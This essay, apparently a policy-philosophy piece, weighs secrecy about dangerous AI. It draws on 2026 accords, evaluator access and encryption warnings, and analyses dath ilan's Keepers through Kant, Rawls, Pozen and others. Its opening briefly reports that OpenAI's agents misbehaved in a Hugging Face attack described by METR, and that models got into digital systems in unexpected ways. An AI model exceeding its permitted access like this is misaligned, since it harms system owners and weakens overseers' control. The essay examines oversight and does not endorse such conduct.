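On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company can see systems it never releases and notice if the final report omits a test result. This would help with Kokotajlo's first concern because more people could check the safety work.

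Whether it helps with the second depends on what evaluators can say afterwards. If they sign a strict confidentiality agreement, they join the small group that knows, and the public still has to trust that group. METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack is a good precedent because it describes in detail how OpenAI's agents had behaved.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord's name comes from an executive order of the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order puts no obligations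 on private companies. The firm adds that voluntary commitments like those in the accord can still shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

For two months the accord had few public deadlines. On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by the end of the year they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that their models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent committee of each board to have met by then to review compliance.

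These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises. But none of the milestones The Standard lists commits a company to publishing its auditor's findings. The company also hires the auditor, and the accord doesn't require the company to act on a bad report.

In early October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees America's spy agencies. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from iDNES.cz, describes the force's job as coordinating the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes another of Clayton's tasks, planning responses to "SI-enabled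 threats". These tasks could conflict, because an official responsible for both may learn of a danger that he could reduce only by slowing down an American company.

Kokotajlo had predicted that only a few people at the top of a company and a few in the executive branch would know. The Force lets the companies communicate directly with such a group, run by a man whose job is to keep secrets. That doesn't mean the group is hiding an AGI, and Trump said it would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). These consultations would be a check on the Force only if the Force told those consulted something they didn't already know.

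### Outages and a warning about encryption

Two episodes late in the year showed how the government talks about AI dangers when it does not want to give details. In November, U.S. airlines cancelled flights, Microsoft's Outlook email failed and JPMorgan Chase had disruptions. An internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, also went down. NSA (2026) attributed its own outage to "scheduled routine maintenance".

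Clayton gave more detail on television. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that he said the agency had been repairing a flaw, announced the month before, that people had found with a lot of help from AI. The two accounts are compatible, because installing a repair is maintenance, but someone who read only the first would not have known that AI was involved.

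By the time Mother Jones published its article, the NSA's outage was the only one anyone had publicly tied to AI. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and denied any connection with AI or an attack, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and the aviation authority hadn't found the underlying cause. Many people, including Clayton, thought the outages were too strange to be unrelated. They may have been right, but a run of bad luck would have looked much the same. Once officials have been vague about one case, people find it harder to believe ordinary explanations of the others.

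The second episode concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand future quantum computers, after showing the result to the government and outside cryptographers. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) quotes the cryptographers' conclusion that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from practical. Anthropic said that today's systems were safe but that it now had less confidence in lattices for the long term. Because the work and the review were public, people who found the announcement alarmist could say exactly why.

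Two days later the NSA announced, in much vaguer terms, that leading AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that it wasn't clear whether this referred to Anthropic's work. The agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the agency as calling the threat "significant". But in a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions would fit an attack that is real but still expensive, or one that works only against certain systems.

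Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, then drew more attention to the secret. In a post reproduced in full in Robinson (2026), *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, he wrote that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet. According to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*, he said the briefing had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that protect much of the internet.

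There is a good case for this kind of partial disclosure. Unlike an unaligned AGI, weak encryption has a known remedy, because replacements already exist. But installing them everywhere takes years, and the government's deadlines run from 2030 to 2035. If the NSA published the discovery now, attackers could use it long before most organisations had switched, but organisations would have no reason to hurry if the agency said nothing. The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so each month of delay exposes more messages.

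Outsiders began guessing at the secret anyway. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, studied the wording of the NSA's guidance and thought it might be a reason to abandon certain elliptic curves sooner. The Czech report *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that this was his interpretation of indirect hints. Another researcher, Nadim Kobeissi, said in Cybernews' *No longer a drill* that the idea that these curves were broken was only a hypothesis. Valsorda may have guessed wrong, but his method was sound. Soviet translators learned something from a sentence missing from the Smyth report, and a list of which codes to stop using first is a much bigger hint.

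Prince's vague posts hurt some investors and helped others. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting” About the End of the Internet*, reports that Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell by nearly 12% the next day. Shares in Cloudflare, which sells protection to websites and had offered quantum-resistant encryption since 2022, rose by 15%. Critics accused Prince of spreading fear to promote his business. He may simply have been worried, since Cloudflare also moved its own deadline for full protection from 2029 to 2027, which costs money. Customers and investors couldn't tell, because he said he had to withhold the facts that would have settled the question.

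## Whether hiding a danger from citizens can be legitimate

Most people accept that a spy agency may withhold the details of a code-breaking discovery while telling everybody to change their codes. They would be less comfortable with an agency that hid the existence of code-breaking and quietly reorganised the economy around it. Both secrets might save lives, so the discomfort is partly about whether the people keeping the secret have any right to keep it, as well as about results.

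Power is legitimate when those who hold it have the right to decide, even if they decide badly, so a foolish tax can still be legitimate. A burglar who finds a terrorist's bomb and disarms it may save a street, but he gains no authority over the neighbours. Similarly, the Keepers could be correct about the danger of AGI and still have no right to hide it from a billion people.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

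The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, which means he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), he asked when a utilitarian may break ordinary moral rules. Some exceptions do no harm even if everybody knows about them. In his example, a man lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. If that is right for him, it is right for every voter, and a general belief that people lie about their votes only helps keep the ballot secret.

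Other exceptions are harmless only while they are rare. If everyone chose celibacy, humanity would die out, but society can openly permit it because most people don't want it. Lying is different because people tell the truth partly out of a belief that lying is wrong, and Sidgwick expected this belief to fade if they learned that useful lies were permissible. Someone with a good reason to lie would therefore have to hide his reasoning as well as the lie. Sidgwick concluded that an act might be right if nobody found out about it but wrong if everybody did. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret, though he published it in a book.

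A defender of the Keepers can adapt Sidgwick's argument. The Keepers hide a fact and Sidgwick was discussing moral rules, but in both cases a policy works only while few people understand it. Sidgwick thought the need for secrecy would vanish in a community of "enlightened Utilitarians", who would all reason alike, and dath ilan is closer to that than Earth is. Secrecy could still be needed there, because if one citizen in a million would try to build AGI after hearing of the idea, a population of a billion would contain a thousand such people.

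Sidgwick's cautions are less helpful to the Keepers. He thought these cases must be rare, because a conscientious person can hardly ever be sure that a hidden exception will do no harm. He also observed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for its own members, it usually does so for their convenience rather than the public's benefit. The Keepers hide subjects that threaten nobody's survival, such as sadomasochism, so their secrecy is no longer a rare exception.

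In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick against philosophers who think moral principles must be public. They argue that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, must accept that it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly.

Peter Singer gave an everyday example in his book *One World* (2002), in a passage reprinted in Pomona College's student handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. Some people object that if moralists demand large sacrifices for strangers, their listeners will abandon morality instead of giving more. Singer answered that if this is true, moralists should publicly ask for less than they believe is required. The economist Bryan Caplan has accused him of doing that, and called it a noble lie. Singer can't easily clear himself by denying it, because someone who followed such a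 policy would deny it too. The Keepers have the same problem when they reassure people that their secrets are benign.

*Publicity in morality*, a reply to the two philosophers, notes that they accept strong reasons to support openness in most cases. So they have shown at most that concealment can be right in principle. A defender of dath ilan still has to show that the Keepers' secret is one of the exceptions.

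### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom gives a reason to think such a case could arise. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are technologies that do good, and grey balls do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. For example, he imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

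Bostrom thinks societies like ours would not survive that discovery. Police can't reliably stop individuals before they act, no world body can reliably stop governments, and some people will always want to cause destruction. He proposes effective global governance and policing good enough to catch almost anyone in advance. In an extreme version of such policing, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones that officials can monitor. Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis may be true, we have some reason to develop the ability to prevent destructive acts, but we must weigh that reason against the danger of tyranny. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build this surveillance system now.

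Dath ilan has both remedies, and the highest Keeper's request for pervasive surveillance would make sense to anyone who accepted the hypothesis. But the argument supports giving a government strong powers, not letting it hide the reason for them. Citizens of dath ilan accept the rule that every aircraft must carry a transponder partly because they know the reason for it.

To justify concealment as well, a defender has to add that the reason is dangerous to know. This is plausible for the kitchen-made bomb, since a warning that common materials are enough would lead people to experiment. It is less plausible for AGI on dath ilan, where a builder would need advanced chips that a world government could control at the factory. The harder something is to build, the less harm comes from people knowing that it is possible. The defender's best answer is that chip controls may fail one day, and people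 will still remember the idea.

### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a political act affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour because it wants continuous territory. If the state announced this principle, its small neighbours would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the plan was unjust.

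The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes two limits of the test. The test can show that a principle is wrong but not that it is right. A despot with overwhelming power would lose nothing by announcing that he executes rebels. The test also applies to principles, so it doesn't forbid every secret act. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find an empty house, but they can say openly that they sometimes carry out surprise raids.

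Whether the Keepers' policy passes Kant's publicity test depends on how it is worded. Nobody could announce the principle "hide from everyone that machines might out-think people", because the announcement would reveal the secret. But the Keepers could announce that a trusted body will hide any idea that would endanger everyone if it spread, and dath ilan has more or less announced this. Kant gave no rule for choosing between a narrow wording and a broad one. The test would forbid the police raid if the principle behind it were worded very narrowly, and would permit almost anything under a broad enough wording.

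David Luban, an American legal philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests looking at why publicity would defeat a plan. The failure counts against the plan if the reason is morally respectable, as it is when the small states unite to defend themselves, but not when the gangsters flee the raid.

Disclosure might defeat the Keepers' plan on dath ilan in two ways. A few reckless people might start building AGI, and no one is obliged to let them. Many citizens might also vote against the plan because they wanted faster computers, less surveillance or their own history back. They would be exercising an ordinary right, even if they were mistaken about the danger. Secrecy guards against both outcomes, but by Luban's standard the Keepers may use it only to stop the reckless builders, not to avoid losing a vote.

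### Williams, Rawls and Estlund

The English philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence. He had in mind a few administrators who know the true principles of morality but leave the people they govern with simpler ones. He objected that such rulers don't answer to the people they rule in terms that both sides could discuss.

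The Keepers have a partial defence, because they share the citizens' morality and differ from them only in what they know. Every dath ilani would agree that extinction is bad, so the defender says that citizens would approve of the secrecy if they learned the facts. But the Keepers themselves judge what citizens would approve of, and a colonial governor could have made the same claim about his subjects. Luban adds that it isn't enough to show that most people are foolish. Someone who wants to let leaders decide in secret must also show that the way a society picks its leaders makes them wiser than everyone else, whereas the Keepers are wiser only because Yudkowsky wrote them that way.

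In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone must be able to know the principles of a just society and know that others accept them. This publicity condition rules out any principle that works only while people are unaware of it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he added that citizens should be able to know the general beliefs about society on which the principles rest.

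Dath ilan has trouble meeting this further requirement. Its citizens know the principles of their government well enough, but they can't examine the general belief that thinking machines could kill everyone. The share of talent that goes to survival, the pace of computing and the amount of surveillance all depend on that belief. Keeping it secret therefore affects the whole arrangement of society, unlike the secrecy of a police raid, which concerns one evening.

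Rawls also thought that people who use political power should justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse, which he called public reason. The case for preventing AGI would easily qualify, because people don't need a particular religion to object to extinction. The Keepers withhold this justification even though they could offer it to everyone.

David Estlund, another American philosopher, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that someone may be correct about what you should do without being your boss. He calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor who knows that you ought to stop smoking has no right to search your house for cigarettes. Even if the Keepers' judgement is as good as it is in the stories, we still need a separate reason why they may use it to rule people who haven't heard the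 evidence.

Estlund imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders an unhurt passenger to help the wounded. The passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks she has authority over the passenger anyway, because refusing would be wrong in those circumstances. Similarly, it might be wrong for a dath ilani to refuse the Keepers emergency powers if everyone would otherwise die.

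The passenger, however, can see the wreck, so he can judge whether the attendant's orders make sense and object if she starts sending people back into the fire. Most people under dath ilan's emergency powers don't know there is an emergency. It has also lasted for generations, while the passenger's will be over by evening.

### Secrecy under a public rule

Several theorists have looked for a democratic way to keep government secrets. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, argues that a government may keep a policy secret only if the decision to allow such secrecy was public. Citizens can debate what kinds of information officials may withhold, who decides and for how long, without learning the information. For example, voters can approve undercover policing without knowing any agent's name.

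Officials can keep a lot secret under such a rule. American agencies may answer a request for a document by refusing to confirm or deny that it exists, which is called a Glomar response after a ship the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the practice as defensible as long as the permitted grounds are open to public discussion and somebody checks how officials apply them. A citizen who gets this response doesn't know what the agency holds, but he knows that the agency may answer this way, and he can campaign to change that.

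Dath ilan's trust in the Keepers amounts to a general mandate of this kind. People normally read a general permission as covering the sort of thing they had in mind when they gave it. Someone who authorises a friend to pay his bills while he is abroad has not agreed to let her sell his house, even if the sale turns out to be wise. The Keepers' mandate would clearly cover hiding the recipe for a plague, but it is much less clear that it covers a secret that redirects the work of a fifth of the world's ablest people.

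David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) describes the problem more exactly by distinguishing deep secrets from shallow ones. The legal distinction comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who was writing about disputes between private people. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, the secret is shallow, and she can ask what happened. If she doesn't know about the meeting, the secret is deep, and vigilance won't help her. Scheppele thought deep secrets were unjust unless there was a strong reason for them. Pozen notes that she didn't allow for kind ones, such as a surprise birthday party.

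Pozen, a lawyer, argues that government secrets lie on a scale from deep to shallow. He measures depth by how many people know that there is a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. While only the agency and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers find out, the number of people who know barely changes, but the plot may well collapse, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they are used to objecting.

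By the first measure, the secret of AGI on dath ilan is not especially deep, since the hidden project may employ millions of people. By the others, the secret looks much deeper. Those who know have all joined the same project under the same discipline, so they resemble the CIA's officers more than the visiting lawyers. Ordinary citizens don't know that a danger has changed their economy, or that their friends' early retirements are part of the response, and they may not learn either fact in their lifetimes.

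A defender can reply that the citizens do know, in general terms, that the Keepers hide things. This reply raises what Pozen calls the problem of specification. Any secret becomes shallow if it is described broadly enough, since everyone knows that governments have secrets. Kant's test runs into the same difficulty. One sensible answer is to describe the secret at the level of detail where knowing it would change what citizens do. Knowing that "the Keepers know something dangerous" changes very little, but knowing that "the Keepers have slowed down computing and hidden a fifth of our best minds" would change how people vote, what they study and where they invest, so the secret should be judged by the second description.

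The depth of a secret also affects whether other remedies work. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), a summary for people who use freedom of information laws, points out that people can't request a document unless they suspect it exists. Pozen wants governments to disclose their secrets in general terms so that people can at least ask about them. But Jenny-Brooke Condon, an American law professor, has drawn attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. People may know that an agency is hiding its treatment of prisoners and still be unable to stop it.

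### Sagar's doubts about the watchers

Many people would respond by letting some outsider in on the secret. Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* traces this idea to English writers of the seventeenth century, after the country had executed its king and become a republic. James Harrington and John Milton agreed that a large assembly can't keep secrets, and proposed that the people's representatives should entrust sensitive business to a small council. Their critic Clement Walker complained that England had exchanged one king for "forty tyrants", the members of the council, who did everything in secret. The Keepers are a council of this kind, and Walker's complaint is also the main one against them.

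The political scientist Rahul Sagar accepts that states need secrecy but doubts that anyone can reliably police it. Judges rarely know enough about foreign affairs to say what harm a disclosure would do, so they tend to believe the government. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a plane crash from the widows of men who had died, without any judge reading it. The report, which became public about fifty years later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

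In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of the book for a CIA journal, Manosevitz explains why Sagar has little more faith in Congress. Congress has to rely on the executive for information about secret programmes, and the few members who are briefed can't lawfully reveal what they hear or start a public investigation. It does better at investigating abuses that somebody else has already exposed.

Another proposal is an independent panel to decide which secrets are justified. *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (Sagar, 2013), a short article about the book, gives several reasons to expect trouble. The panel would need to know the whole political situation to tell whether an official was hiding a crime or a delicate negotiation. Its members would weigh public participation against security according to their own values, since nobody can measure either objectively. Because its rulings would matter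 so much, politicians would try to fill it with allies, and if the panel worked in secret, citizens couldn't tell whether the politicians had succeeded. Sagar's example is the American court that approves surveillance. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 what the court had been allowing, many people stopped trusting the court as well as the spies.

According to Sagar, officials who break the law to expose wrongdoing have done more to check secret power than judges or legislators have. But nobody elected these leakers, they may not understand the harm they do, and most stay anonymous, so the public can't judge their motives. Sagar still thinks the public must tolerate leaks, while treating them with suspicion, because no other check is as credible.

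Dath ilan can't use leaks as a last resort. A leak about the mistreatment of prisoners exposes misconduct and leaves the country about as safe as before, but a leak about AGI would reveal what the Keepers were hiding. A conscientious insider who thought the Keepers were abusing their power might therefore stay silent for the same reason they do. An employee of an AI company is in an easier position because the public already knows that AGI may be possible. She can report that her employer has built one, or has ignored a warning, without telling anyone how to copy it.

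### Can Representatives consent without the reasons?

A defender of dath ilan can also appeal to the vote in which 324 Representatives approved the plan without hearing the reasons for it. The vote was not foolish. Suppose a Representative initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Civilization faces a hidden danger this serious. Suppose also that the highest Keeper would make her plea 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 0.1% of the time if it weren't, through error or corruption. After hearing her, the Representative should put the chance of a real danger at about 90%. If the rate of mistaken or corrupt pleas were 1% instead of 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 48%. These numbers are invented, but either result would justify drastic precautions against extinction.

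However, a vote can be sensible without being informed consent. The Representatives could not judge whether the Keeper's remedy suited the danger, whether a milder one would be enough, or whether halting computers would cause more deaths than it prevented. They could only decide how much they trusted her.

Trust can sometimes be enough for consent. If a patient tells his surgeon to do whatever she thinks best and spare him the details, most people would say that he has agreed to the operation. But he could have asked for the details, and he was deciding only about his own body. The Representatives could not get the details when they voted, and they were giving up the right to an explanation on behalf of a billion people who would not learn that they had lost it.

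The Keeper told the assembly that she was withholding her reasons, so calling this a fraud would be too harsh. The vote most resembles a grant of emergency powers, for which the usual safeguard is an expiry date. The assembly could have approved the plan for one year. By then the system for containing information would have existed, and a dozen Representatives drawn by lot could have heard the full argument and recommended whether to continue. Telling twelve more people would have added little risk, because the people in a large hidden project already knew the secret. If something like this did happen later, dath ilan's case is much stronger, since people outside the Keepers would have approved the plan knowing what it was for.

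Even then, only the Representatives of that generation would have consented. Dath ilan's present citizens were born into the arrangement. Every society binds people to laws they didn't choose, but it normally lets them read the laws and campaign for their repeal.

### Errors that nobody can see

The Keepers might be overestimating or underestimating the danger of AGI. If AGI is much less dangerous than they believe, dath ilan has given up generations of better computers, and perhaps the medical discoveries that would have come with them. If it is more dangerous, or if the hidden project has made a mistake about alignment, outsiders who might have spotted the mistake don't know there is anything to look for. Dath ilan has several ways to correct its government, and each works better against errors that people can see.

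Prediction markets can't correct a mistake about AGI that the Keepers and the project share, since no other trader knows that the subject exists. The Keepers' bid against computer lessons partly remedies this, because it is a prediction of how people will later vote and so leaves the judgement to future voters, who may know more. But if the secret lasts, those voters will be as ignorant as the present ones, and a policy can go on winning votes because nobody knows what they have lost by it.

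The Keepers' honesty protects citizens against lies but not against honest mistakes, and people who have devoted their lives to a secret project have strong motives to keep believing in it. Honest Keepers would admit an error once they noticed it, which is a valuable safeguard, but they would have to notice it themselves.

Dath ilan's citizens also hold a yearly festival at which they practise overthrowing the government. A population that can coordinate a revolt is hard to oppress in obvious ways, and the practice gives the Keepers a reason to stay popular. Citizens could also rise against the shallow part of the secrecy and demand their history back, if enough of them decided that no reason could justify hiding it. But they cannot resent the loss of computers they have never imagined, so they would have no grievance to revolt over.

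The researchers in the hidden project are the people most able to correct the Keepers, because they know about AGI and are among the cleverest people on the planet. If a large minority of them concluded that the danger was exaggerated, the Keepers would have to listen. How well this works depends on whether dissenters can reach anybody besides their superiors. Pozen's example of the Justice Department lawyers suggests adding people to the project whose job is to argue for telling the public, and whose careers don't depend on the project continuing.

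### The best defence and the best reply

The Keepers' defender can argue that they are doing what the citizens asked, in the only way the task allows. Extinction would end every citizen's rights along with their lives, and no later vote could reverse it. Disclosure is also irreversible, because people can't unlearn an idea, while the government can end its silence at any time. The citizens knowingly created a body to hold dangerous ideas on their behalf, and they would have been foolish to demand that it describe each one. Nobody in power gets rich from the secret. The defender can add that nearly all citizens will be grateful if they ever learn the truth.

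Much of this is a persuasive defence of hiding how to build AGI. It may even justify hiding the possibility for a while, if the idea really is so easy to act on. The claim that the task allows no other way is the weak point. The Keepers could have told everyone that some unnamed technologies threaten human survival, that the government was slowing down several fields as a result, and that a large secret project was working on the problem. They could also have disclosed the number of people involved and the date of the next review. Citizens would still not have known about AGI, but they would have known what they were giving up and could have voted on it. Pozen recommends roughly this kind of general disclosure.

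The defender will answer that clever citizens would use such an announcement to guess the rest, and they might, since a list of slowed technologies is a strong hint. The Keepers could blur the list by including some harmless fields, or publish only the total cost. A government may reasonably withhold details that would give away the secret. But it has to withhold them because of that danger and not because a vote would be inconvenient, and somebody independent has to be able to check its reason. Predicting that citizens will be grateful later doesn't replace that check, because any government that deceives its people can make that prediction, even when it is wrong.

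### Four cases compared

The arguments above suggest five tests for any secret of this kind. The first is whether a public rule was set in advance, as Thompson requires. The second is whether there is an outside check by well-informed people, a condition that follows from Sagar's doubts. The other three are how much the secret covers, whether it will end, and whether anyone can correct a mistake in the meantime. The table applies these tests to dath ilan, the wartime bomb project, an AGI that a company has built and told nobody about, and a dangerous model that a company has announced but restricted, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

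| Test | Dath ilan | Manhattan Project | Undisclosed internal AGI | Announced but restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior public rule | Partly: citizens accept that Keepers have secrets, but never debated one this large | Partly: people expected military secrecy in wartime, but not hidden spending on this scale | Barely: the law protects trade secrets, with ordinary products in mind | Mostly: published safety frameworks and some new laws, though companies write many of the rules |
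| Informed outside check | No: the assembly voted without the reasons | Barely: a few leaders of Congress, from 1944 | No, or only a few officials | Partly: outside evaluators test the model, usually with the company's permission |
| Limited scope | No: it covers history, computing, surveillance and careers | Mostly: one weapon, though a huge workforce | No: the system could work on almost anything, including its successor | Yes: certain abilities and unrepaired software flaws |
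| Eventual disclosure | No date | Yes, after about three years | Whenever the company chooses | The danger at once, the flaws after repair |
| Means of correction | Mainly the Keepers and their own researchers | Little before Hiroshima, elections and Congress afterwards | Managers, and any employee who speaks out | Critics, customers, regulators and rivals |

The restricted model does best. It meets the tests for scope and disclosure and partly meets those for the public rule and the outside check. Its main weakness is that the company still has a large say in who checks it. But people know that the restriction exists, so they can argue about whether the company has set it in the right place.

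The Manhattan Project meets the disclosure test and mostly meets the scope test. It fails the test of an outside check, so scientists who opposed using the bomb without warning had nobody outside the project to appeal to. The public learned of the project after the decision to use the bomb, too late to reverse it. A promise to reveal a secret later protects people only if what the government does in the meantime can be undone.

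A company that hides an AGI fails nearly all the tests, and dath ilan does only a little better, even though the Keepers are trying to save everyone and the company's leaders may be trying to win a race. Good intentions don't count in these tests because citizens can't observe them, and a secretive company would claim to have them too. If a law required the company to tell well-informed officials about the system at once, and the public by a fixed date, its secrecy would be more like the Manhattan Project's.

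Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the table. If the Keepers were right about AGI, their researchers solved alignment, and telling the public any more would have ended in disaster, de Lazari-Radek and Singer would have no complaint left. For a consequentialist, the lack of a public rule or an outside check matters only because it makes disasters more likely. A follower of Rawls could agree that the Keepers had saved everyone and still think they had wronged the public by governing it for generations on grounds it had no chance to examine. More evidence about AGI would not settle this, because the two sides agree about what happened.

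People usually think that a law binds them because of who made it and how, even when they dislike what it requires. Philosophers call this feature content-independence. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* starts from it to ask whether a democratic state can use power secretly and still have authority over its citizens. A defender of the Keepers can use the idea to argue that a citizen needn't know a policy's content to be bound by it, as long as the right people approved it in the right way. An opponent can agree that citizens needn't know the content, but answer that they must at least be able to find out who decided and how. In dath ilan, the decisive vote took place in a closed assembly, and most of the people it binds don't know that it happened.
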